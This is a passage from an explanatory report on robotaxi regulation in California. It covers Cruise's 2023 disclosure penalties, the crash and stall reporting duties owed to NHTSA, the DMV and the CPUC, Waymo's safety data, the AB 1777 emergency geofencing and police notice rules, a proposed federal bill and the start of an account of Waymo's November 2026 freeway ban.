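On 13 October a DMV official reportedly asked "where is the 9 camera view?", which suggests that Cruise had opened the nine-camera file ten days earlier. Yet people who watched that file to the end, including the city's officials, noticed the second movement immediately. A Cruise employee seeing it for the first time compared it to a "jolt of lightning". Most likely, Cruise opened the right video and it froze, or somebody stopped it, before the dragging. Both sides could then have been honest about what they remembered. That would still be a poor defence for Cruise, because its employees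 could have told the DMV about the dragging in one sentence.

### The pause and the penalties

The DMV's order applied only in California, but on 27 October Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets to "earn public trust". NHTSA had opened an inquiry on 16 October into whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. In early November Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said the corrected version would have kept the car still after the October collision. In December it cut 24% of its staff, and by late January eleven employees who had some part in the regulatory briefings had left. SFist (2024) reports that Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million.

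The penalties from public bodies were much smaller, and all of them concerned what Cruise had disclosed.

The California Public Utilities Commission opened its case on 1 December with the *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). A Cruise employee had telephoned commission staff on 3 October and, by the staff's account, told them only that the car stopped on impact and contacted remote assistance. The commission did not get the full video until 19 October. Cruise maintained that its employee had offered to show the video during the call, but the commission's analyst denied this. Under the commission's rules, a company can mislead it by omission without meaning to, so the commission did not have to determine Cruise's intent.

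Cruise first offered $75,000. In June 2024 the commission settled on $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). This was the maximum only under the statute the commission applied, although press coverage called it the maximum. The December ruling had also cited a law allowing up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counting separately. That would have come to $1.5 million for 15 days, but the law is a fallback for cases with no other penalty. The commission declined the SFMTA's request for an independent investigation and relied on the report Cruise had commissioned, as SFist noted.

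Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024. Federal rules required a written report within a day of the crash and an update on the tenth day. According to the order, both left out the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November 2023. The company also accepted two years of closer supervision, with regular reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations.

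In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in a federal criminal case and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company meets their conditions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise admitted responsibility for that charge ten months after publishing its lawyers' view that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The charge concerned the written report to NHTSA, so it does not settle what happened at the DMV meeting, but it makes the lawyers' conclusion harder to accept in full.

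The three public penalties add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of what Cruise reportedly paid the woman its car had dragged.

### How much did the permit power cause?

General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to grow the business and increasing competition. NHTSA closed its defect inquiry in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of Cruise's driving software was running on public roads.

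The state's permit power caused the shutdown in California. NHTSA had the full video from 3 October and an open investigation, but Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers until the DMV acted. The recall alone might have stopped them for only a few weeks, since Cruise had a software correction ready by early November. The suspension lasted much longer. When the CPUC imposed its penalty the following June, NBC Bay Area reported that the passenger permit was still suspended, with no date set for reinstating it.

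The evidence that the DMV's order caused the national pause is less direct. Cruise made that decision itself, while federal and state officials were both investigating it. But it had kept driving for eleven days after NHTSA opened its inquiry, and it stopped everywhere within three days of the DMV's order. That timing suggests that losing its permits in its home state influenced the decision more than the federal inquiry did.

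General Motors chose to close Cruise, and a parent company with more faith in the business could have kept funding it while it recovered. The suspension made continued funding harder to justify. It stopped Cruise from collecting driverless fares in San Francisco and left Waymo to build up a service there, which was part of the competition that General Motors later cited. I think the suspension was a major cause of the closure, but nobody can say whether General Motors would have kept funding Cruise without it, because robotaxis were expensive even before the crash.

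### Would a company that disclosed everything have been suspended?

Formally, the DMV could have suspended Cruise even if the company had been honest, because it listed unsafe performance as a separate ground and the recall confirmed the defect. The department had also been worried enough in August to ask Cruise to take half its fleet off the streets.

The DMV's actions in October suggest that it suspended Cruise more because it believed the company had withheld video than because of the crash itself. It had the full video on the 13th, yet the cars ran for another eleven days. Staff may have needed that time to study the footage and prepare an order, but in August the department had obtained a large overnight cut in the fleet just by asking. On 16 October, according to messages that Cruise later published, a DMV official said the department wanted to close out the incident before moving on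 to the company's expansion plan. The official does not seem to have been preparing to shut the service down. A week later, a political consultant reported hearing from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it believed it had not seen the full video. This is hearsay, but it fits the accusations at the meetings. Quinn Emanuel also attributed the suspension to a "self-inflicted wound".

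So a company that had described the dragging plainly on 3 October would probably have avoided an indefinite suspension. More likely, it would have agreed to a pause until it fixed the software, and its expansion would have been delayed for a long time. If so, the DMV's response depended at least as much on whether it could trust the company as on the danger from the car. That gives operators a strong reason to report their worst crashes fully, but it is less reassuring for pedestrians, because a faulty car is just as dangerous to them when its operator is candid.

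## What robotaxi companies must report, and who sees it

Every penalty Cruise paid to a public body was for leaving information out of its reports. In California, a robotaxi company now reports to NHTSA, the DMV and the CPUC. No rule requires it to tell any of them promptly when its stalled car delays a fire engine, unless a police officer writes up the incident.

These are the main duties of an operator that carries paying passengers in driverless cars:

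| | NHTSA | DMV | CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash with the automated system engaged at any time in the previous 30 seconds | The same crashes, if in California; a driverless car stuck in a traffic lane until a person retrieves or drives it; total miles | Every trip; each collision, citation and complaint; each stall of two minutes or more that needs outside help |
| Deadline | Five days for serious crashes, otherwise the 15th of the next month | As for NHTSA for crashes, otherwise the end of each quarter | One month after each quarter, but crash reports go in at the same time as NHTSA's |
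| What the public sees | Nearly all of each report | The reporting rules do not require publication | Quarterly files, with redactions |
| What the company may withhold | Software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative | Trade secrets, under public records law | Whatever it claims as confidential, while the claim is pending |

### Crashes, breakdowns and stalls

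NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If a robotaxi brakes oddly and someone alleges that this made one car hit another, its operator has to report the crash, even if the robotaxi touched nothing.

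The five-day deadline applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs a tow. Under the previous version, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day. They no longer have to report many small collisions. If a driver backs into a robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the operator need not report it, but it must report the same damage if the robotaxi hit the other car. A late or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

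NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential, including the narrative of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to this, because researchers and the public use the narratives to understand how a crash happened. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* asks for federal approval to keep collecting the reports. If NHTSA drops the order, California DMV rules would require companies to keep sending the state the same reports.

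The DMV used to know much less about commercial fleets. According to a California State Assembly background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV's earlier rules required crash reports only from companies that were testing, although companies with commercial fleets sent them anyway. The department learned about stalled cars from social media and the news.

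Operators now have to report "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must state how long the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. The first quarterly reports were due on 30 September 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

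The DMV also replaced its "disengagement" reports, which counted how often a test driver or the system had to switch off the self-driving mode. The replacements include reports of hard braking, which can be an early sign of crash risk. The Assembly paper cites a study in which 58% of the automated-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But only test fleets have to file braking reports, and only for roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. In its letter about the draft rules, *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) complained that the city has virtually no such roads.

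The CPUC collects the most detail about stalls. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as a stop that lasts longer than a set time and that the car cannot end without outside help, including advice from a remote assistant. This definition is wider than the one operators wanted while the rules were being written, which would have covered only cars that staff had to fetch.

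The company must file an individual record for each stoppage of two minutes or more. The record gives the location and duration, whether a passenger was aboard, and when any staff set out and arrived. It also states whether the car blocked a fire station, obstructed crews with lights and sirens on, or stopped inside an emergency scene. Stoppages between 30 seconds and two minutes appear only in fleet averages.

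### One blocked fire engine

Suppose a Waymo car blocked a San Francisco fire engine inside its station for more than two minutes, as one did in June 2023, but hit nothing and hurt nobody.

NHTSA would get no report, because there was no impact. Whether the DMV got one would depend on how the car started moving again. If a remote assistant suggested a path and the car drove itself away, the stop would probably not count as an immobilization, since nobody retrieved the car or drove it. The stop would count if a firefighter got in and moved the car. Even then, the company could dispute whether the car had been in an "active travel lane". The SFMTA asked whether a fire station's apron is one when no engine is coming or going, and the phrase stayed in the final definition.

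The CPUC would get a full record, but one to four months later, depending on when in the quarter the stall happened. The company could also claim the details as confidential. Small changes to the story give different results:

| What happened | NHTSA | DMV | CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car blocks the engine for 90 seconds; remote advice frees it | No | Probably not | Only in fleet averages |
| Same, but for four minutes | No | Probably not | Yes |
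| After four minutes a firefighter drives the car away | No | Yes | Yes |
| The engine squeezes past and does $3,000 of damage to a parked car | Probably | Probably, as a crash | Yes |

One way the DMV could hear of the event sooner is if a police officer issued a notice of noncompliance. The company would have to pass the notice to the DMV within 24 hours if the officer marked it as dangerous. But fire crews do not usually have a police officer with them. The SFMTA also warned that the form relies so heavily on a written narrative that officers may have to return to their station to complete it.

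The fire department could instead complain to the DMV, which can then demand the operator's explanation, location data and video. Cities therefore have a reason to keep their own records, since the DMV can only ask about events it knows of.

### Why cities keep their own logs

Waymo's and the city's counts of robotaxi problems differed widely during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo voluntarily told the CPUC that its 829 cars operating in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, and that 96% of these ended without anyone having to retrieve the car. The city found 42 incidents in its own records for roughly the same hours, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

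The DMV's immobilization rule was not yet in force. If it had been, Waymo might have had to report only the other 4% of stoppages, or about 64. The total for that evening could therefore be 1,593, 64 or 42, and NHTSA would have received no reports unless there was also a crash.

The city's figure came mostly from calls to 311 and 911, with a few reports from fire officials and transit operators. It included only incidents with a specific location, and a quarter of them involved more than one car. The SFMTA thinks its staff missed many others because they were busy dealing with the emergency. The log is therefore a poor guide to how often cars stall, but it is more useful for showing how stalls affect other people. For example, an immobilized Waymo delayed a transit vehicle and its passengers by 41 minutes.

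San Francisco could not check its list against Waymo's because the company had claimed the detailed CPUC records as confidential. The city lacked the durations and locations it would need to tell, for instance, whether cars tended to get stuck near fire stations. Austin also keeps and publishes a log of incidents.

According to the California Legislature, AB 3061, a bill in the 2023–24 session, would have required the DMV to share reports of mileage, stalls and certain traffic violations with local transport authorities on request. The DMV would later have had to publish those reports with trade secrets removed.

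### The fight over trade secrets

Waymo's best-known case on public disclosure began in October 2021, when the DMV told the company that someone had requested its deployment permit application. The DMV let Waymo black out what it considered secret. According to Government Technology, the version the DMV sent out omitted even some of the department's own questions. Kennedy notes in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology* that the disputed subjects included how Waymo would handle emergencies and what it would do if a car drove where it was not supposed to.

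The requester challenged the redactions. Waymo dropped some of them, and the DMV said it would release the rest unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued in January 2022 and won a preliminary injunction the next month, as Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* reported.

The Sacramento County Superior Court explained its reasoning in *Order to Show Cause re* (2022). California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". The judge found that Waymo had given detailed reasons for its redactions and that there was no evidence that either exception applied.

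But the DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester, whose name never became public in the case, did not appear. The judge therefore had no evidence that anyone urgently needed the information. A fire department that wanted to know how to deal with a stalled car might have provided that evidence. Because Waymo kept its permit file secret without opposition, the case is weak evidence of how a contested one would end.

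The dispute at the CPUC is about stoppage records, not permit files, which may contain engineering and business methods that a rival could copy. Stoppage records mostly describe where a car stood on a public street and for how long, which anyone nearby could have seen. The companies have a better argument for protecting the complete set of records, which might reveal where a fleet is busiest or how its remote staff work. That could justify removing some fields or delaying publication, but it is a weak reason to withhold the location of a blocked fire station from the fire department.

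Waymo and its trade association also argued that the public might misread data about routine stops. The commission called this premature and said it could decide later what to publish and in what form. San Francisco had asked it to settle in advance which fields were public, but the commission left the claims unresolved in 2024. In February 2026 the city was still asking it to reject them. The SFMTA warned that ride-hailing companies had litigated similar claims for more than a decade.

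The CPUC publishes part of what companies file. Based on these filings, Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million requests for Waymo rides in California in the last quarter of 2025, with 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 completed trips. It also notes that the fields on severe injuries and deaths are heavily redacted. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs* warns that the public files may lack vehicle numbers, trip details or entire tables while the commission reviews confidentiality claims.

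### How safe is Waymo?

Waymo has the strongest safety record these data can support. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and its mileage from the company. They based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and state mileage data, adjusted to match the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service.

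Waymo had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with any reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types studied.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which does not run a robotaxi service, has since reached a similar conclusion, finding 68% fewer crashes. The 68% and 96% figures measure different kinds of crash, so the lower figure does not mean that Waymo became less safe.

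The main independent criticisms are about gaps in the data. San Francisco asked the DMV to collect mileage by county and large city, because driving downtown tests a car differently from driving on quiet suburban roads. The SFMTA said leaving this out "profoundly limited" useful safety comparisons. The final rules require total mileage for each car but not mileage by city, so outsiders still depend on the company for local figures. When a company redacts its crash narratives, outsiders also cannot easily check its account of who did what.

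Researchers also have to set the human benchmark carefully. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones, and an estimate that is too high makes robotaxis look safer by comparison. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. That is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis make the streets safer than they are now, but sober professional taxi drivers would be a higher standard.

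These objections could shrink Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to eliminate a gap this large, especially now that an insurance research group has also found one. The result applies only to Waymo, though, so a new operator cannot use it as evidence about its own fleet.

### Illustration: three crashes in a million miles

In this invented example, human drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles. A new robotaxi company has driven 1 million miles there and had 3, so it announces that its cars are 25% safer.

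Crashes are partly luck, so a fleet with the same underlying risk might have had 1 or 6 over the same distance. To find the range of risks that fit the result, start with the high end. If the true rate were 8.8 per million miles, the company would have had 3 crashes or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At the low end, with a true rate of 0.6, it would have had 3 or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval runs between those two rates. Here is how it narrows if the company keeps having crashes at the same pace:

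| Miles driven | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 million | 30 | 3 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| 20 million | 60 | 3 | 2.3 to 3.9 |

After 1 million miles, the cars could still be anywhere from about six times safer than human drivers to more than twice as dangerous. The whole interval falls below the human rate of 4 only in the last row. A fleet of 200 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would take nearly three years to cover that many miles, and by then the company would have changed its software many times. A bigger difference shows up sooner, which is why Waymo's results became clear for injuries in general before serious ones.

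It is much harder to show that a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. Human drivers cause so few deaths per mile that a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 to 300 million miles without one before anyone could be 95% confident that it was doing better. The California State Assembly paper counts two deaths and 218 injury crashes in reports to NHTSA since 2021, across all companies. Without each company's mileage, those totals cannot show which fleets are safe.

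### What a crash rate leaves out

Crash data now show with some confidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but the data don't measure how often the cars get in the way of emergency crews. If a robotaxi blocks a street and delays an ambulance, the patient may be worse off, but the company's injury rate does not change because there was no collision.

Even with full access to the CPUC's records, it would be difficult to compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers on obstruction. Human drivers also block fire engines, but there is no matching set of reports for them. The length of the delay may also matter more than the number of stops, since a human driver can usually move the car when a firefighter shouts. The DMV requires operators to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, but none of its regular reports covers how often they do. San Francisco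 asked for monthly figures on this. It also asked the DMV to set standards for how quickly a company's staff must reach a stalled car, because city crews had waited as long as 90 minutes.

The CPUC could already calculate some of what the cities want. It has the time, place and length of each long stoppage, along with a reporting field for blocked emergency crews, and the DMV now collects mileage. Combining these data would give each company's statewide rate of obstruction per million miles. To calculate the rate for a single city, someone would first have to get the local mileage from the operator.

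## Fire, police and blackouts: California's emergency rules

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to tell a robotaxi company to keep its whole fleet out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its cars. When a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, police can also file a formal notice to bring it to the DMV's attention. Both powers come from Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, and the April 2026 DMV rules that implement it. Neither power lets a city limit the size of a fleet or ban a service.

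### The blackout, the shooting and the fireworks

AB 1777 was law but not yet in force when San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025. The 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stalled nearly 1,600 times. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. With lights out across much of the city, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. A company may have enough remote staff for ordinary days, when cars need help at different times, but too few for a blackout, when many need it at once.

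In Austin in 2026, a civilian filmed a single Waymo car blocking an ambulance and other emergency crews after a gunman killed three people outside a bar. The police news site Officer.com described the video alongside *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article that it republished. Such a delay can be more dangerous after a shooting than in a blackout, though nothing in the description suggests that this one led to a death.

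The third incident came on 4 July 2026, three days after California's new powers took effect. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked parking for hours, KQED reported. The law firm Witherite Law says dozens of cars stopped in travel lanes, blocked shuttle buses and had to be towed. According to ABC7 News' *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), the idle cars added to traffic that was already heavy, so it is unclear how much of the jam Waymo caused.

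Four days later the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, told developers that driverless cars showed a "clear pattern" of interfering with emergency crews, according to Witherite Law. On 16 July San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". Lurie wanted companies to prove that their cars were ready for large crowds and unusual traffic, KQED reported. The letter marked a change of tone for Lurie, who had promoted Waymo as good for the city's economy and image.

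### Thirty seconds to answer, no deadline to move

In incidents that San Francisco's fire department logged in 2023, crews often had to wait for a robotaxi company to move its car. AB 1777 is meant to shorten that wait in two ways, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, 2024).

The first is a telephone line for emergency officials, free to public agencies and open whenever the company has a car on a public road. A person must pick up within 30 seconds. Each robotaxi also needs a two-way voice device, so that a firefighter beside the car can reach a person just as quickly without looking up a number. Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

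The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. Neither the law nor the DMV's deployment rules set a deadline for moving a blocked car. The 30-second limit will be hardest to meet on a night like the blackout, when hundreds of cars need advice and fire crews are calling about several of them.

The second is manual override, which lets police and firefighters stop or move the car. A Nashville police officer did this with a Waymo that was blocking a downtown junction, according to Officer.com. AB 1777 does not require every car to have an override, but if a car has one, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. A robotaxi built without a steering wheel or pedals, like the one made by Amazon's Zoox, may give firefighters no manual controls, in which case they again depend on the remote staff.

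To back these duties, the law bars the DMV from renewing or reinstating a permit, or approving an expansion into new places or conditions, unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on the telephone line, the voice device and the override. Deployment permits don't expire, so the condition on renewal has little effect. The condition on expansion matters a great deal to Waymo, which plans to grow its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). However, the company writes the certificate itself, and it doesn't have to apply to add cars on streets where it already has permission to operate.

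The voice device requirement is also the part that federal law might displace, as Covington has pointed out. Under California's own statute, NHTSA regulations prevail where the two conflict.

### How an emergency geofencing directive works

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map. Companies already use geofences to keep their cars inside a service area. AB 1777 lets officials request a temporary one around an emergency by sending an "emergency geofencing message".

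Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send a message to keep robotaxis out of an area, and the law does not limit this power to them. They can do so only in an emergency, which the law defines as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The sender can identify the place by address, junction or coordinates, and must specify how long the cars should stay away. Officials can extend the time.

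The message goes to the company, not to the cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The law doesn't require the cars to be gone within two minutes, though news reports have often said it does. A car travelling at 15 mph covers half a mile in two minutes, so one that starts half a mile from a fire could reach the hoses before the company has to redirect it.

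The California DMV's draft rules were stricter. According to the DMV's marked-up text, they defined an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless operation "is prohibited" until the agency that sent the message allowed travel to resume. After commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777, the DMV changed the definition to match the statute, so that the company's duty is to issue the instruction. Yet the DMV's announcement of the final rules described the stricter version, in which cars inside the zone must exit, no others may enter, and a violation may lead to a restriction or suspension. If a company sends its instruction on time and a car enters the zone anyway, the company can argue that it complied with the statute, but the DMV could still treat the car's behaviour as a safety problem under its general powers.

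Officials also have to set up the system before they need it. Once an agency tells the company that it wants to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days to explain how. If an agency first asked on 1 July, the company could lawfully have taken until mid-August to answer, after the fireworks. San Francisco may have been further ahead, since its fire chief, Dean Crispen, said in late July that "a lot of these things are already in place."

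A geofence would have helped unevenly in the three incidents:

- **The blackout.** It could have kept more cars from entering the dark streets. It would have done little for a car already stopped at a junction and waiting for advice.
- **The shooting.** California's law has no force in Texas, but under a similar law a dispatcher could have kept other robotaxis away. The crew facing the car in front of the ambulance would have needed the voice link or the override.
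- **The fireworks.** A crowd at an annual fireworks show is neither sudden nor unexpected, so officials might have had no legal ground to send a message until the jam itself became an emergency.

The last case helps explain why Lurie asked the state for more power within weeks of the law taking effect. A city can foresee most of its worst traffic, but AB 1777 does not let it close an area to robotaxis in advance.

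### One notice, from the officer to the DMV

Until July, California police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation. The state issues those tickets to a licensed person, a DMV spokesman named Groveman told the Los Angeles Times, and there was none in the car. In September 2025, San Bruno police saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them but could not write a ticket.

Suppose a San Bruno officer now sees a robotaxi run a red light. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, this is what can follow:

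1. **The officer fills in the form.** It records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the software was driving. If the car's behaviour seemed dangerous, the officer can mark the form for priority review.
2. **The company gets the notice.** After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it where the car keeps its registration papers, or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
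3. **The company forwards it to the DMV.** It has 72 hours from receipt, or 24 if the officer asked for priority.
4. **The DMV investigates.** It can demand video, sensor data and the commands that the software gave. It can also ask for every other incident of the same type, which turns one red light in San Bruno into a question about the whole fleet.
5. **The DMV decides what to do.** It can accept a software correction, restrict part of the permit, or suspend or revoke it, under the usual rules on notice and hearings.

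A company that receives a notice of noncompliance has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Covington describes the 72 hours as the company's time to respond, but the company does not owe the police a reply. The rules do not require an officer to send the DMV a copy after a traffic stop, so the department may depend on the company to report itself. The DMV warns that a company that fails to report can lose its permit.

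The time limit starts when the company receives the notice, but the time of receipt may be unclear if the notice is a piece of paper left in an empty car. In November 2026 someone filmed a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket still on its windshield.

Under AB 1777, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute that the violation happened. The company is at greater risk if it ignores the DMV's questions or answers them misleadingly. Either gives the DMV a separate ground for suspending it, as happened with Cruise.

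### Is a record worth more than a fine?

The notice carries no fine, though news reports often call it a ticket. Soon after the legislature passed AB 1777, Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported critics' complaint that the law did not say what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to report one. An earlier version of the bill would have let the DMV respond to a violation with limits on area, hours, road type, speed and weather, according to an Assembly committee's analysis. The enacted law left these out, but the DMV later wrote similar restrictions into its own rules.

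Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, that a ticket for a few hundred dollars makes little difference to a large firm. Koopman saw some merit in the argument that recording violations is enough, but thought the result depends on what officials do with the record.

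Parking tickets, which do carry fines, support the first half of that. Waymo's fines in San Francisco came to $957,008 between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, or about $115 a ticket, according to Gazetteer SF. Spread over a Bay Area fleet that grew from roughly 800 cars to 1,200, that is perhaps $10 or $15 a week for each car, which a taxi can earn back in one ride. The number of tickets rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, and Waymo had received nearly as many again by 19 July 2026. Much of the increase must come from the larger fleet, but the fines clearly did not stop it.

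Maxwell notes that 577 of these tickets came from one stretch of kerb near Pier 39, and that the most common offence was stopping in spaces meant for vehicles such as tour buses. Each fine penalises a single violation, but a record of all the tickets can reveal a shared fault that a map correction might fix. Waymo says it is working on its parking.

So the DMV is probably right that action on a permit is the bigger threat. Groveman said that the department may restrict or suspend a permit if a company cannot correct a problem or keeps repeating it. But nothing requires the department to act. Under California's points system for human drivers, the DMV presumes that a driver who collects four points in a year is negligent, and may suspend the licence. AB 1777 rules out that presumption for robotaxi companies, and the DMV's rules set no number of notices that triggers a review.

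The DMV already receives each company's mileage, so it could promise to open an investigation whenever a company's notices of one kind passed a certain number per million miles. A rate would be fairer than a plain count, because a fleet of thousands of cars will collect more notices than one driver however well the cars drive. With a set threshold, companies would know what to expect, and police would have a reason to fill in the form.

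ABC7 News has also reported that San Francisco might soon fine companies whose cars impede an emergency response.

### The first five months

There seems to be no published count of the notices police have sent since July, though the DMV should have one because it must receive every notice. The deployment rules do not require companies to report how many geofencing messages they receive or how quickly their cars leave, so fire departments that want to know whether the system works will have to time the cars themselves.

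The known incidents are a poor substitute for those figures. The fireworks jam happened with the new powers in force, but it would be evidence against geofencing only if officials had sent a message and the cars had ignored it. On 10 November a driver filmed a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco as it came close to California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic, then appeared to try to pass them. If this was a violation, it happened in front of officers who could write it up. Maxwell reported the next day that the patrol had not commented.

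*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV, acting faster than any exchange of forms could, barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department cited that incident and another in which three cars drove into a construction closure. The ban makes the threat behind the notices more believable, because it shows that the department will restrict even the largest operator, but it doesn't show that the notices themselves matter. Under the rules, the DMV can question a company after any credible report from an agency or the public, including one on a public website, so a widely shared video can start the same inquiry as a police form.

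### The Mullin bill

Waymo's cars also operate outside California, where the state's rules don't apply. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman whose district lies just south of San Francisco, announced a bill on 28 July 2026 that would set similar rules nationwide. Lurie, the city's fire and police chiefs and the head of its transport agency joined the announcement, according to *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). Mullin's office also lists Austin, Phoenix, Las Vegas and Dallas among the cities where the cars have got in the way of emergency crews.

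The U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) copies California's rule that companies must answer the phone within 30 seconds, and would give them 90 days to comply after the bill becomes law. Before starting in a new place, a company would have to give every local fire, police, emergency and transport agency a contact, a guide to its cars and a short "rescue sheet" for use at the scene. The federal government would publish the guides and sheets on one website. It would also have two years to write a minimum standard for how crews can move, disable or tow a car, and companies would then normally have another year to comply.

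On geofencing, the bill goes further than California:

| | California | Mullin bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send a notice | Emergency officials, including dispatchers, police and first responders | First responders and any federal, state, tribal or local agency |
| Ground | A sudden, unexpected emergency | An emergency, disaster "or other safety hazard" |
| Two-minute deadline | From receipt, to instruct the fleet | From issue, to comply, unless federal rules set another process |
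| Duration | Set by the official, who may extend it | Up to 72 hours, and the sender may reissue it |
| Penalty | Action on the state permit | Federal civil penalties |

The bill's wider ground might have covered the fireworks, since a jammed car park with no way out is arguably a safety hazard even when it is foreseeable. The bill would also add the fine that critics found lacking in California's rules. That fine would be much larger than a traffic ticket because the bill uses the penalties for breaking federal vehicle safety law. But a city could only send the notice. If a company ignored it, the federal government would decide whether to punish the company, and a fire department in a state with weak permit rules would have no state or local regulator to turn to. The bill has no clause that displaces state rules, so California could keep its own.

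Waymo's position on the bill is less clear than some coverage suggested. ABC7 News reported that the company supported the proposal, but the statement quoted in its report praises the idea of minimum national guidelines. Mission Local (2026) noted that Tiffany Moore, Waymo's head of federal policy, did not say whether the company backed the bill itself. Waymo has little reason to oppose the main duties, since it already has to meet most of them in California and a national standard would put the same costs on its rivals.

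The legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act as H.R. 10033 and says it has been introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, Mullin will have to reintroduce it.

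## California bars Waymo from freeways, November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state but let them keep carrying passengers on other roads. Waymo had already tried twice to correct the fault that led to the ban on its own. The sanction was narrower than the one the DMV imposed on Cruise in 2023, which stopped that company's driverless service altogether.

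### Construction zones in April, May and November

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, which made long trips practical. Police1 reported that a passenger could ride 45 miles down Highway 101, from near San Francisco City Hall to San José's airport.

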